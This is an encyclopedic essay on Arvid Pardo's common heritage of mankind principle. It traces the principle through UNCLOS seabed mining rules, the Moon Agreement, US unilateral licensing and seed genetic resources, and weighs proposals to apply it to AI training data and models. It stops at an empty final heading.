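# The common heritage of mankind: Arvid Pardo's seabed principle and its application to AGI, data and compute

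## Pardo's 1967 proposal and the principle it set out

The common heritage of mankind is a principle of international law. A resource that falls under it belongs to no state or company, and a common body manages it for the benefit of all people, including future generations. The two main treaties that contain the principle are the 1979 Moon Agreement, which covers the Moon and its natural resources, and the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which covers the minerals of the Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Newer texts use "humankind" instead of "mankind". In *International Lawyers and the Uses of the Notion of Common Heritage*, a history of the idea among lawyers, Galindo (2026) notes this wording in the marine biodiversity treaty that entered into force on 17 January 2026.

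Lawyers usually credit the principle to Arvid Pardo, Malta's first ambassador to the United Nations, who proposed it for the seabed in 1967. He did not coin the phrase. In July of that year, a conference of more than 2,000 lawyers and judges had called the high seas "the common heritage of all mankind", and in 1966 US President Lyndon Johnson had said that the ocean floor must remain "the legacy of all human beings". Galindo finds that others had already suggested most of what was in Pardo's principles, but Malta was the first government to put them before the General Assembly and ask for a treaty.

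### Malta's request

In 1967 Malta had been independent for three years. Pardo had a Maltese father and a Swedish mother, and he spent much of the Second World War in Italian and German prisons for organising groups to aid the Allies. Elisabeth Mann Borgese, his ally in the campaign for a new law of the sea, tells the story in her introduction to his collected speeches, *The Common Heritage* (1975). After the war he worked for the UN until Malta's independence, including thirteen years in the division that dealt with colonial territories.

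According to Galindo, Pardo admitted in 1993 that the first aim of the proposal had been to put Malta on the map and the second to win it the headquarters of an international institution. Helping poor countries came after those. Some people suspected that a larger power had prompted the proposal, and a US congressman asked whether the Maltese were a sounding board for the British. Pardo replied that nobody had prompted his government to make it.

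On 17 August 1967 the Maltese mission sent the UN Secretary-General a note verbale (a formal diplomatic note) proposing a new item for the General Assembly's agenda. The Permanent Mission of Malta to the United Nations' *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda* (1967) argued that the deep seabed was the only part of the planet that no state had yet appropriated, and only because nobody could reach or use it. It warned that new techniques were about to change that, and that advanced states would then compete to take the seabed, build military installations on it and deplete its resources for their own advantage.

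Malta therefore wanted a treaty built on four principles. No state could appropriate the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Exploration had to be consistent with the UN Charter. Use of the seabed had to safeguard the interests of mankind, with the net financial benefits used mainly to develop poor countries. The whole zone had to remain peaceful permanently. An international agency would take jurisdiction "as a trustee for all countries" and control all activities there.

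### The speech of 1 November 1967

Pardo presented the item to the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and security, in a speech of more than three hours. He spent the morning describing the danger and presented his proposals in the afternoon. The United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967) covers the morning portion.

He began with minerals. Manganese nodules are potato-shaped lumps of metal ore that lie loose on the ocean floor, mostly several kilometres down. Pardo took his figures from *The Mineral Resources of the Sea*, a 1965 book by John Mero, who had estimated the metal in the nodules of the Pacific alone:

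| Metal | Tons in Pacific nodules | Years of supply at the 1960 rate of consumption | Years of supply from known land reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 358 billion | 400,000 | 100 |
| Nickel | 14.7 billion | 150,000 | 100 |
| Copper | 7.9 billion | 6,000 | 40 |
| Cobalt | 5.2 billion | 200,000 | 40 |

Mero put the cost of mining, shipping and processing at about $28.50 a ton and the value of the recoverable metal at $40 to $100 a ton, which would have made seabed mining very profitable. But his figures were uncertain. Pardo himself mentioned that estimates of the total weight of Pacific nodules ran from about 90 billion tons to 1,700 billion. The lower estimate is smaller than the weight of manganese alone in Mero's tally, so the tally depends on the higher one. Galindo points out that many of Mero's predictions, above all those about profit, did not come true. In 1967, though, Pardo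 expected large-scale exploitation within a decade, and he told the committee that a prototype mining submersible for depths of up to 4,000 metres was already under construction. He also foresaw a problem that later negotiators would spend years on, which was that large supplies of metal from the sea would hold down prices for the developing countries that exported the same metals from land.

Under the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf, a coastal state had sovereign rights over the adjacent seabed to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that to "where the depth of the superjacent waters admits of the exploitation" of its resources. The second limit was not fixed, so each advance in drilling or dredging would push the legal shelf further out. Shigeru Oda, a Japanese professor of international law, had concluded that all the submerged land in the world already counted as continental shelf,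 to be divided along median lines between opposite coasts. Pardo said that on this reading, whoever governed small islands such as Guam, St Helena or Easter Island would gain rights over millions of square miles of ocean floor. The United States had already leased tracts under several hundred fathoms of water.

Other lawyers disagreed with this reading of the convention. They stressed the word "adjacent" and held that the drafters never meant to include the deep ocean. Pardo described both views. Galindo suggests that he had a reason to press the literal one, because states needed a new treaty only if existing law let whoever got to the deep seabed first claim it. If the law already protected the seabed, a better interpretation would be enough.

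Pardo predicted that if the Assembly did nothing, there would be an arms race and a scramble for territory. Nuclear submarines helped deter a first strike because they were hard to find, and tracking devices on the ocean floor could expose them. States might also place missiles or anti-missile systems there. Any such installation would need guarding, so its owner would soon claim the water above it. The scramble for territory would surpass the colonial division of Africa and Asia, and "the strong would get stronger, the rich richer". Pardo warned poor coastal states against hoping for a share of a divided ocean. He thought a country with the technology to mine a rich deposit would hardly leave it alone just because it lay under the theoretical jurisdiction of a state that could not.

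In the afternoon, Pardo asked the Assembly to declare the principles, freeze new claims of sovereignty until states had agreed on a definition of the continental shelf, and set up a body to prepare a treaty and then an agency. He wanted the agency to hold jurisdiction, in words Borgese quotes, "not as a sovereign, but as a trustee for all countries". A trustee looks after something for others and may not treat it as its own. Pardo's agency would also have wide powers to regulate, supervise and control, which would make it far more than a forum for discussion among states.

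Pardo estimated that the agency would have a gross income of around $6 billion a year by 1975 if it was created in 1970 and national jurisdiction stopped at about the 200-metre depth line or twelve miles from the coast. He expected at least $5 billion of this to remain after expenses for the development of poor countries. The boundary mattered because most of the known wealth of the seabed, including oil and gas, lay on or near the continental shelves. Borgese describes how the agency's prospects shrank as coastal states extended their claims outward.

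Pardo's proposal was broader than its title suggested. He spoke of an agency with power over activities "on or under the oceans", and years later acknowledged that he had hoped to replace the freedom of the seas altogether. According to Borgese, Pardo confined the formal item to the seabed because the great powers would otherwise have kept it off the agenda.

### What the principle means

*Arvid Pardo* (Buttigieg, 2016) contrasts the common heritage principle with two older categories from Roman law. A *res nullius* is a thing nobody owns yet, and the first to take and hold it becomes its owner. European states used this rule to justify much of their colonial expansion. A *res communis* is a thing that anyone may use but no one may own. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued in *Mare Liberum* (1609) that the sea was a *res communis*, and that Spain and Portugal therefore could not shut Dutch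 ships out of the Indian Ocean.

The freedom of the seas works well for shipping because one voyage leaves the sea unchanged for the next. It works badly for mining because, if anyone may mine without permission, those with the equipment take the ore and everyone else has a right they cannot use. Common heritage keeps the ban on ownership but adds a manager whose rules bind every user and gives people who did no mining a claim on the proceeds.

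Pardo deliberately chose "heritage" over "property". He told a seminar in 1970 that property "is a form of power" and that in Roman law it included the right to misuse the thing owned. Buttigieg notes that Pardo also avoided saying that the seabed belonged to mankind as a whole. In Pardo's view it belonged to nobody, and people had only a right to use it under common management. UNCLOS, however, later vested the rights to the Area's resources in mankind.

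Writers on the subject usually list five elements:

- **No appropriation.** No state, company or person may claim any part of the territory as its own.
- **Common management.** An international body decides who may use the resource and on what terms.
- **Benefit sharing.** Part of the money, access or technology gained from the resource goes to states or people who did not exploit it, with preference for poor countries.
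- **Peaceful use.** The territory stays free of military activity.
- **Care for future generations.** Present users must pass the heritage on in good condition.

The first concerns ownership, the second control and the third revenue, and states can accept one without the others. The list is also neater than Pardo's 1967 proposal. His principles for the treaty, which Galindo reproduces, included free scientific research and protection of the marine environment but nothing about future generations. His later account of the idea includes a duty to pass the heritage on to them.

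### From the speech to the 1970 Declaration

Most governments neither rejected the proposal outright nor embraced it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all asked for careful study first. When the debate resumed on 13 November, in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1526th Meeting* (1967), the French delegate congratulated Malta, said that the basic principle of the freedom of the sea "must above all be upheld", and proposed a working group. But he shared Pardo's worry that the seabed could hardly serve mankind if digging at any distance from the coast gave the digger exclusive rights. Nigeria wanted the resources "exploited collectively for the sole benefit of the world community". Chile had sought assurance that the plan stopped where national jurisdiction began, and Pardo had given it. Within two weeks, some states understood the proposal as a plan for joint exploitation,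 others as an addition to the freedom of the seas, and others as a scheme that would leave their own coastal claims alone.

The Assembly set up a committee of thirty-five states to study the question and made it permanent a year later. By then the Soviet Union had moved from caution to hostility and was calling the notion an "illusion". In 1969 the Assembly adopted a moratorium of the kind Pardo had asked for, but that November Japan's delegate regretted that the committee had failed to agree on a set of legal principles (United Nations, *First Committee, 1678th Meeting*, 1969). The military question moved faster once the UN had handed it to separate disarmament talks, which led to a 1971 treaty against nuclear weapons on the seabed. The treaty was narrower than Pardo's proposal for a wholly peaceful ocean floor, but both superpowers wanted it.

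On 17 December 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration of Principles, resolution 2749, by 108 votes to none with 14 abstentions. It declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its resources to be the common heritage of mankind. Borgese wrote that this raised the principle to a norm of international law. That is a generous reading, since an Assembly declaration does not by itself bind states as a treaty does. Buttigieg holds that the principle has become treaty law but not customary law, which binds even states outside the treaty.

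States could agree on the words because the Declaration left it to a later treaty to settle where the international seabed began, what powers the agency would have and how to divide the money. Developing countries could read it as a right to a share of the world's wealth, including mining technology, while industrial countries could read it as an orderly system of licences for their own companies. Buttigieg concludes that nobody ever reconciled these readings.

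The disagreement was also not simply between rich and poor countries. Many developing countries with long coastlines supported the common heritage while also claiming exclusive economic zones of 200 miles, which would remove most of the seabed's oil from the common heritage. Pardo accepted the 200-mile limit in 1971 as unavoidable, and later complained that the heritage had dwindled to "a few fish and a little seaweed". He also disagreed with the majority about management. His 1971 draft treaty provided for a system of licences, and he never became enthusiastic about the plan for an international mining company, which most developing countries came to see as the central issue.

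The later history of the principle turns on four dates:

- **1979:** The General Assembly adopts the Moon Agreement, which extends the principle to the Moon and its natural resources.
- **1982:** UNCLOS opens for signature on 10 December, with the rules for mining the Area in Part XI.
- **1994:** The General Assembly adopts an agreement that changes Part XI to win over industrial states, and UNCLOS enters into force.
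- **2025–26:** The United States moves to license mining in the Area under its own law, outside the international system.

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since applied the idea to the data that AI models learn from and to compute, the chips and data centres that train and run those models. They have also applied it to the profits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

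## Who may own the resource: the seabed, the Moon and AI training data

Almost every state accepts that nobody may own the deep seabed or the Moon. States disagree about whether a company may own what it removes from either place, and about whose permission it needs first.

### What the treaties forbid

Two articles of UNCLOS, both in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, settle the ownership of the Area. Article 136 is one sentence long and makes the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Article 137 turns that into rules:

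1. No state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area or its resources, and no state, company or person may appropriate any part of it.
2. All rights in the resources belong to mankind as a whole, and the Seabed Authority acts on its behalf. Nobody, including the Authority, can sell ore that still lies on the seabed.
3. Once a miner has brought the ore up, it can change hands, but only under Part XI and the Authority's rules. Other states may not recognise a title that someone acquired in any other way.

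Under an annex to UNCLOS, a licensed miner owns the metal it recovers from the moment of recovery. The convention bans taking metal without the Authority's permission, but the Authority relies on governments to enforce the ban. Every party to UNCLOS has promised not to recognise any right to ore mined without a licence.

Article 11 of the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), the Moon Agreement, applies the same ban to the Moon. The Moon's surface, subsurface and "natural resources in place" may not become the property of any state, organisation or person. Building a base gives the builder no title to the ground under it. But the Moon has no counterpart to the Seabed Authority. The parties agreed only to create a mining regime when exploitation "is about to become feasible", with equitable sharing of the benefits and special consideration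 for developing countries and for countries that had helped explore the Moon. In the meantime, scientists may collect samples, and missions may use local material to support their scientific work.

Article 11 does not settle whether a company may mine for profit before the regime exists, or who would own the product. Much depends on the words "in place". On one reading, they protect lunar ice only until someone extracts it.

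### The Moon Agreement without the space powers

The campaign against US ratification of the Moon Agreement came mainly from the L5 Society, a group that promoted human settlements in space. Its representative, Leigh Ratiner, led the opposition at Senate hearings in July 1980 and argued that the agreement was hostile to free enterprise and private property. He proposed a register of claims that would give holders exclusive use of a site without ownership of the land. S. Neil Hosenball, NASA's general counsel and the chief US negotiator, defended the agreement by comparing it with mining rights inside the United States. The committee was not persuaded, and the United States never signed.

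Mirasola (2024) attributes the Moon Agreement's failure to fear of the redistributive economic policies that people associated with common heritage. That fits the American debate but does less to explain why the Soviet Union, which had no private mining companies to protect, also stayed out. In McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*, Wedenig and Nelson point to a declassified American memorandum of September 1971 about the Soviet draft of the treaty. Its author thought the draft largely repeated the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and that Moscow had proposed it "largely as a time consumer", to keep the UN's space committee busy. The United States would support it anyway. The memorandum is better evidence of how the talks began than of how they ended, because the final text came eight years later and included mining provisions that had no counterpart in the 1967 treaty.

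The Moon Agreement entered into force in 1984, after five ratifications. No state that launches its own astronauts has joined. France and India signed in the early 1980s but have not ratified. Saudi Arabia acceded in 2012, signed the American-led Artemis Accords in 2022, and less than six months later gave notice that it was leaving the Moon Agreement. No state had previously withdrawn from any of the five UN space treaties. The Saudi government gave no reason, so the link with the Accords is a guess, though an obvious one. The withdrawal took effect in January 2024 and left 17 parties.

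The United States developed a rival reading. The Outer Space Treaty, which all the space powers have ratified, forbids "national appropriation" of the Moon and has no rule on mining. A US law of 2015 entitles American citizens to own, transport and sell any space resource they recover, and disclaims sovereignty over the place it came from. Luxembourg and Japan have since passed similar laws. In April 2020 an executive order declared that the United States does not view space as a "global commons". The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding commitments on lunar exploration, followed that October. Signatories affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", in the wording reproduced in Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty*. Jordan became the 63rd signatory in April 2026, according to *Jordan signed the Artemis Agreements*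 (2026).

Mining the Moon is usually compared to fishing on the high seas, which nobody owns, though whoever catches a fish there owns the fish. This is a reasonable reading of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, but it means the ban on appropriation has very little effect where the valuable material is scarce and concentrated in a few places. A company that has removed the ice from a polar crater has little need to own the crater.

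Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands belong to both the Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords, and Australia has told the UN's space committee that the two are compatible. Wedenig and Nelson doubt this, because signatories of the Accords intend to extract resources first and use that experience to contribute to international rules, whereas the Moon Agreement can be read as requiring the rules first. They also note that the preamble of the Accords affirms the other four UN space treaties by name but omits the Moon Agreement.

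### American licences for the seabed

Congress had already made the same argument about extraction at sea in 1980, when it passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act during the UNCLOS negotiations. The act lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore the international seabed and then permit them to mine it commercially. It disclaims any American sovereignty over the seabed or ownership of it, and treats mining, like fishing, as a freedom of the high seas. Congress presented the act as a stopgap until a treaty came into force. Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan passed comparable laws, and the group agreed to respect one another's sites. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, but nobody went on to mine. The allies eventually joined UNCLOS, while the United States stayed outside.

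The act was little used until 24 April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, directing NOAA to speed up licences and permits under it. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary. The company already took part in the international system through other subsidiaries, which hold exploration contracts from the Seabed Authority and are sponsored by Nauru and Tonga.

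In August 2026 NOAA published the firm's combined application for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). It also certified the exploration part, the first such certification since Trump took office. On 30 September two conservation groups, including the Center for Biological Diversity, sued, according to the Center's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Their complaint is procedural. They say NOAA had released none of the relevant material for public review, including studies of the effects of the proposed work. On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA to decide on both the licence and the permit by mid-December, according to a Reuters report carried by Marine Technology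 News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

The Metals Company is no longer the only company seeking American rights to mine the international seabed. Most of the commercial interest is in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Mongabay's *US deep-sea mining claims in Pacific's high seas now rival the area* (2026) mapped the applications there and found that companies had sought or obtained American rights over an area about half as large as the area the Authority has designated for mining. Most of these applications were made within a year and a half, while the Authority has been issuing licenses for 25 years. A fuller version, published as The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026), describes overlaps with sites the Authority has already contracted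 out, with sites it reserves for the benefit of developing countries, and among the American applications themselves. Most of these claims are still applications, and commercial mining has not begun anywhere. But some applicants want permits to extract and sell minerals, which no company has yet requested from the Authority.

#### Does the ban bind a state that never joined?

The United States argues that a treaty binds only its parties and that it is not a party to UNCLOS. In Mongabay's *US stakes competing claims to Pacific seabed mining areas, challenging UN authority* (2026), the reporter Elizabeth Claire Alberts says the country signed UNCLOS but did not ratify it. In fact, it signed only the 1994 Agreement, which it did not ratify either. The error matters a little because a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending.

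The reply is that the ban has become customary law and so binds the United States anyway. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. has already accepted "common heritage of mankind" principle in previous agreements* argues that the United States has accepted the principle repeatedly, even in its own seabed legislation. The United States did accept the principle. It voted for the 1970 Declaration, and its 1980 seabed act cites that vote. But Congress added that it had expected a future treaty to define the principle, so the act is weak evidence that the United States accepted the Authority as the only body that may license mining.

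A rule becomes customary law when states widely follow it and believe the law requires them to. The ban on territorial claims meets both conditions, and the United States agrees with everyone else on it. The evidence for a customary ban on mining without the Authority's permission is weaker. Most lawyers hold that custom forbids such mining, and nobody did it for three decades after UNCLOS came into force. But it would not have been profitable in those decades, so states' restraint is poor evidence of what they thought the law was. Buttigieg, who regards the common heritage principle as treaty law only, therefore has a better case on mining than on territorial claims.

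For a company, the more practical problem may be Article 137's duty of non-recognition. Ore has to be smelted and the metal sold, and most of the world's smelters and buyers are in states that have joined UNCLOS. The Metals Company has run trials with a smelter in Japan, which is a party. If Japan allowed in nodules mined under an American licence, its government would have to explain why this was not recognition. It is unknown how firmly governments will hold to the duty. In November 2026 the Authority was taking outside legal advice on how to respond to the American claims.

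### Ownership claims on AI

Writers who apply the common heritage principle to AI apply it to quite different things. Khong and Mon (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind*, apply it to the basic components of AI. They describe a developer applying an algorithm to a dataset to obtain a model. They object to patents, copyright and similar intellectual property rights that restrict basic components, because fewer people can then experiment with them. They would free these components and treat them as an intellectual commons.

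The tools Khong and Mon discuss include open-access and open-data licences. Under such a licence, the owner keeps the copyright but gives everybody standing permission to use the work. This makes the licences easy to adopt, but they cover only the works that owners choose to release. They create no managing body and collect no money, so a licensed dataset resembles Grotius's open sea more than Pardo's seabed. A laboratory with a large data centre would also get far more out of free datasets than a university without one. Pardo objected to the same kind of inequality under freedom of the seas.

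Tzimas (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence as Global Commons and the “International Law Supremacy” Principle*, also refers to the common heritage principle by name. Tzimas expects AI to pass from being a thing to being a legal person, and argues that in the period between, when systems are partly autonomous, neither companies nor states should own them or what they create. If an invention does not follow from anything the programmers put in, a patent would give the programmers an unearned advantage, so it would be better not to grant one. Tzimas also thinks technology that might lead to AGI is too important to leave to the profit motive. International law should therefore govern the systems as common heritage, with shared benefits, peaceful use and open research.

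Tzimas concedes that the comparison is loose, since global commons have always been places and AI is not one, and relies instead on the idea that AI will merge with cyberspace and escape every state's control. So far the opposite has happened, as advanced models run in data centres at fixed locations, under companies that answer to national courts. The test for what should go unowned also suits current language models poorly, because hardly anything they write follows from what a programmer put in. Read literally, the proposal would cover most of what chatbots produce. National law moved slightly in this direction on its own when a US appeals court ruled in 2025 that a work needs a human author to have copyright. But anyone can use a picture without copyright, no common body manages it, and the company still owns the model that made it.

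A simpler argument starts from training data. Large language models learn from books, websites, forum posts and computer code that a great many people wrote, mostly without pay and without any thought of AI. On this view, developers have processed an inheritance, and the models belong partly to everyone. Proponents tend to talk of a digital commons or a debt to the public, and seldom of the principle in UNCLOS. The argument is strong as a claim about fairness, but differences between text and ore complicate it as a claim about ownership.

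A seabed nodule takes millions of years to form, and once one company lifts it, no other company can. But a thousand developers can train on the same encyclopedia, because copying a text does not use it up. Pardo's fear of a scramble therefore does not apply to public text. It applies more to data that a company can keep to itself, such as private archives or its users' records. Developers do keep their finished models from others. This raises the same question as the dispute over the Moon, which is whether a company may own what it produces from a source open to all.

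Much of the data also has owners already, which was never true of the deep seabed. Copyright covers most recent writing, and nearly all states are bound by treaty to protect it for at least fifty years after the author's death. Authors who object to AI training usually want payment or a right to refuse, and some have got it. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim over pirated books, about $3,000 per book. Declaring these books the heritage of mankind would weaken their writers' position. Such a declaration would better suit works out of copyright, but anyone may already use those.

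Data also differs from the seabed in jurisdiction. States could declare the Area common heritage without giving up any authority because it lay outside all of them. Data sits on servers inside states, which are already making their own rules for it. Japanese law allows most copying for training, and the European Union lets copyright owners opt out of commercial data mining. An international ban on appropriation would require each government to give up authority it now exercises over an industry that several of them regard as strategic.

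### Seeds and genetic sequences

Governments have tried applying the idea to information once before, with the genetic material in seeds. In 1983 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted the International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources, a non-binding text that described these resources as "a heritage of mankind" that should be available without restriction. It covered the traditional varieties that farmers had bred over centuries, mostly in poor countries, as well as the current breeding lines of commercial seed companies.

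Rich countries with seed industries objected to the second part. In 1989 the member states agreed that plant breeders' property rights were compatible with the undertaking. That left poor countries giving away their farmers' seeds as common heritage and paying for the improved varieties that companies bred from them, so they turned to claiming the seeds as their own. A 1991 resolution recognised that states have sovereign rights over their plant genetic resources, and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity made sovereignty the general rule for genetic material.

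Training data could easily go the same way. If text from everywhere counts as heritage while models remain private property, countries whose people supply much of the text but build few of the models will do better to claim their data as their own. Khong and Mon avoid this asymmetry by treating more than the raw data as heritage, as the drafters of 1983 did when they included breeders' lines. The seed-exporting states would not accept the inclusion of those lines.

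A binding treaty on crop seeds followed in 2001. States keep their sovereignty but pool samples of 64 crops, and recipients may not claim rights that restrict access to the material "in the form received". Breeders can therefore still own what they make from it, but they owe a share of sales if they restrict the use of their product for further research and breeding. The first such payment, about $119,000, came only in 2018.

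Digital sequence information is a closer match for training data. It is an organism's genetic code stored as a computer file, which a company can download and use without handling the organism. The marine biodiversity treaty of 2023 covers such files when they come from organisms in international waters, and no state may claim sovereign rights over marine genetic resources from those waters. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Re-emergence of Common Heritage of Humankind*, McGee, Arpi and colleagues credit developing states with reviving the common heritage principle in the treaty negotiations because, as in the 1970s, they did not want to be left behind. Unless a state opts out, the treaty also covers sequences that researchers collected before it took effect, which is a precedent of some relevance to data that AI developers have already copied. The parties have not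 yet decided what users will pay. Until they do, developed states pay into a fund in addition to their share of the treaty's budget.

In February 2025, the parties to the biodiversity convention opened the Cali Fund for genetic sequences from organisms within national borders. They left open who owns the files and based payment on use. They agreed that larger companies in industries that rely on sequence data, including AI services for such data, should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. Payment is voluntary unless a government makes it compulsory in its own country. The first company to contribute, a British start-up called TierraViva AI, paid $1,000 in November 2025.

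## Who controls access and technology: the Seabed Authority and AI compute

The 1982 text of UNCLOS gave the Seabed Authority control over who could mine the Area and how much metal they could take. It also gave the Authority some control over who else could obtain the miners' equipment. Industrial states refused those terms, and by 1994 the developing countries had agreed to drop most of them.

### One application under the 1982 rules

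Part XI allowed companies and states to mine under contract with the Authority, and allowed the Authority to mine for itself through its own company, the Enterprise. The convention text published by the United Nations is detailed enough for a reader to trace a single application from start to finish.

Suppose a Japanese company wants to mine manganese nodules in the Pacific. A member government must sponsor the company and take responsibility for supervising it. The company surveys an area of seabed large enough for two mines, divides it into two parts of equal estimated value, and hands over its maps, samples and measurements for both. Within 45 days the Authority picks one part and reserves it for the Enterprise or for developing states. The company keeps the other. It does not know in advance which part it will get, so it has good reason to divide the area fairly, and the Authority gets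 a surveyed mine site without paying for the survey.

A commission of fifteen experts then reviews the company's plan. If the experts recommend approval, the Council, the Authority's executive body, can refuse only by consensus, and the applicant's own government does not count towards that consensus. Refusals would therefore have been rare. The contract gives the company exclusive rights to its site, and the Authority cannot rewrite it without the company's consent.

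The production limits were a more serious obstacle. Before selling any metal, the company needed a separate authorisation, which the Authority could grant only if total seabed output stayed under a ceiling. The ceiling protected developing countries that exported the same metals from land, a problem Pardo had foreseen in 1967. It depended on world demand for nickel. If T(y) is the trend value of world nickel consumption in year y, and P is the year in which the first seabed mine opens, then:

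ceiling(y) = [T(P − 1) − T(P − 6)] + 0.6 × [T(y) − T(P − 1)]

Seabed mines could thus supply at most the growth in demand over the five years before mining began, plus 60% of the growth after that. If consumption started at 600,000 tonnes and grew by 3% a year, the ceiling in the first year of mining would be about 108,000 tonnes. The Enterprise had a reserved quota of 38,000 tonnes, and no single operation could produce more than 46,500. That left room for one full-size private mine and about half of another. The limits were to last for up to 25 years, starting five years before the first mine opened.

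The company also had to promise to sell or license its mining technology to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable commercial terms" if the Enterprise could not find equally good technology on the open market. This duty covered designs, manuals and training as well as machines, and it ended ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. A developing state working the reserved site could make the same demand if the Enterprise had not. Either side could take a dispute over the price to binding arbitration. If another firm's equipment was not generally on sale, a harsher clause barred the company from using it unless that firm promised in writing to offer it to the Enterprise too.

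Member governments would fund the Enterprise's first mine in proportion to their UN dues, lending it half the cost without interest and guaranteeing its loans for the other half.

#### Who voted on what

Every member state had one vote in the Assembly, which set general policy by a two-thirds majority. The Council had 36 members. Half the seats went to large consumers of the metals, investors in seabed mining, exporters of the metals from land, and developing states with special interests. The other half were filled to balance representation among the world's regions. Depending on the subject, the Council decided by two-thirds, by three-quarters or by consensus, which meant that no member formally objected. Mining regulations, benefit sharing and amendments to Part XI required consensus, so any Council member could block them.

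That protection did not extend to the review conference, which the Assembly would call fifteen years after commercial mining began to reconsider the whole system of exploration and mining. The conference had to seek consensus, but if it had found none after five years, three-quarters of the member states could adopt amendments. Once three-quarters had ratified them, the amendments would bind all member states, including those that had voted against them, but would not affect existing contracts.

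### Why industrial states refused

The UN conference adopted the convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted no, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982), while France, Canada and Japan voted in favour. On 9 July President Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1982), he pointed out that the states voting no or abstaining produced more than 60% of the world's gross national product.

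The figure made the opposition look more united than it was. Oxman (1994) notes in *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* that the Soviet Union abstained because it thought the terms for early investors favoured the United States.

Reagan objected to five things:

- Some provisions would deter seabed mining.
- The United States would not have a say that matched its interests.
- Amendments could bind the country without its approval.
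- Companies would have to transfer private technology, and national liberation movements might share in the benefits.
- Qualified miners had no assurance of access in the future.

Britain's complaints were similar. According to Hansard (1982), the record of parliamentary debates, the Foreign Office minister Lord Belstead told the House of Lords in December that compulsory technology transfer was unacceptable and that miners could not be sure of getting licences. He said the review conference could "unscramble the whole convention", and that the Authority, which had once looked likely to cover most of its own costs, would now cost governments huge sums. Opposition peers suspected that mining companies were behind the policy, but Belstead denied this.

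The objection to the review conference has the strongest support in the treaty's text. A company that had spent heavily on a mine could keep its contract, but it could not know the terms of its next one, and its government could be outvoted at the conference. The complaint about technology was weaker, because a company had to sell its technology only if nobody else would, and at a commercial price. But the supplier clause could have kept miners from using some useful machines, and the US government objected to the precedent as much as to the cost. Neither problem was urgent, since even Reagan conceded that demand did not yet justify commercial mining.

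Most other industrial states signed the convention but did not ratify it. According to Anderson (1995), in *Resolution and Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, Iceland was the only developed country among the first fifty states to ratify. Anderson wrote as a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, and Britain was one of the states that had refused to sign.

### What changed in 1994

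In 1989 the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries at the UN, offered to discuss the convention without preconditions. The UN Secretary-General opened informal talks on the industrial states' objections the following year. The talks became urgent in 1993, when it was clear that the convention would soon have the sixty ratifications it needed to enter into force. On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted the 1994 Agreement by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions.

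The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) leaves the wording of Part XI in place but overrides it wherever the two conflict. Brown (1995), in *The 1994 Agreement on the Implementation of Part XI*, concludes that it "in effect substantially amends" the mining rules. The main changes were these:

| | 1982 terms | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise funding | Governments lend or guarantee the cost of its first mine | No government has to pay; it must start through joint ventures |
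| Technology transfer | Miners must sell to the Enterprise if it cannot buy elsewhere | The Enterprise buys on the market; states and miners must cooperate if it cannot |
| Production limits | A ceiling tied to growth in nickel demand | No ceiling; trade rules restrict subsidies |
| Council voting | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds, unless a majority in any chamber objects; some subjects still require consensus |
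| Review conference | Three-quarters of states can impose new terms on all | No conference; amendments need consensus in the Council |

The chambers are groups of Council members with a common interest. Four states that consume the metals form one chamber and four investor states form another, and industrial countries were likely to control both. As Oxman explains, any three states in such a chamber can block a decision that would otherwise pass. The Agreement also guarantees a seat to the country that had the largest economy in November 1994, which was the United States. The Assembly lost its independence, because on most subjects it can only accept the Council's recommendation or send it back.

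Mining applications became even harder to refuse. An application that the experts recommend is approved unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, vote against it, normally within 60 days. Oxman says three votes in a chamber of four are enough to save an application, but two are enough, because a tie is not a majority. According to Jaeckel's *The Area and the Role of the International Seabed Authority* (2024), the Authority had approved more than 30 exploration applications by 2021 and rejected none.

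A member state whose company wants to mine can also demand that the Council finish the mining regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider the application, possibly under incomplete rules. Nauru made this demand in 2021 for a subsidiary of The Metals Company, and the Council had not finished the regulations when the deadline passed in 2023.

#### Did the deal empty the principle or save it?

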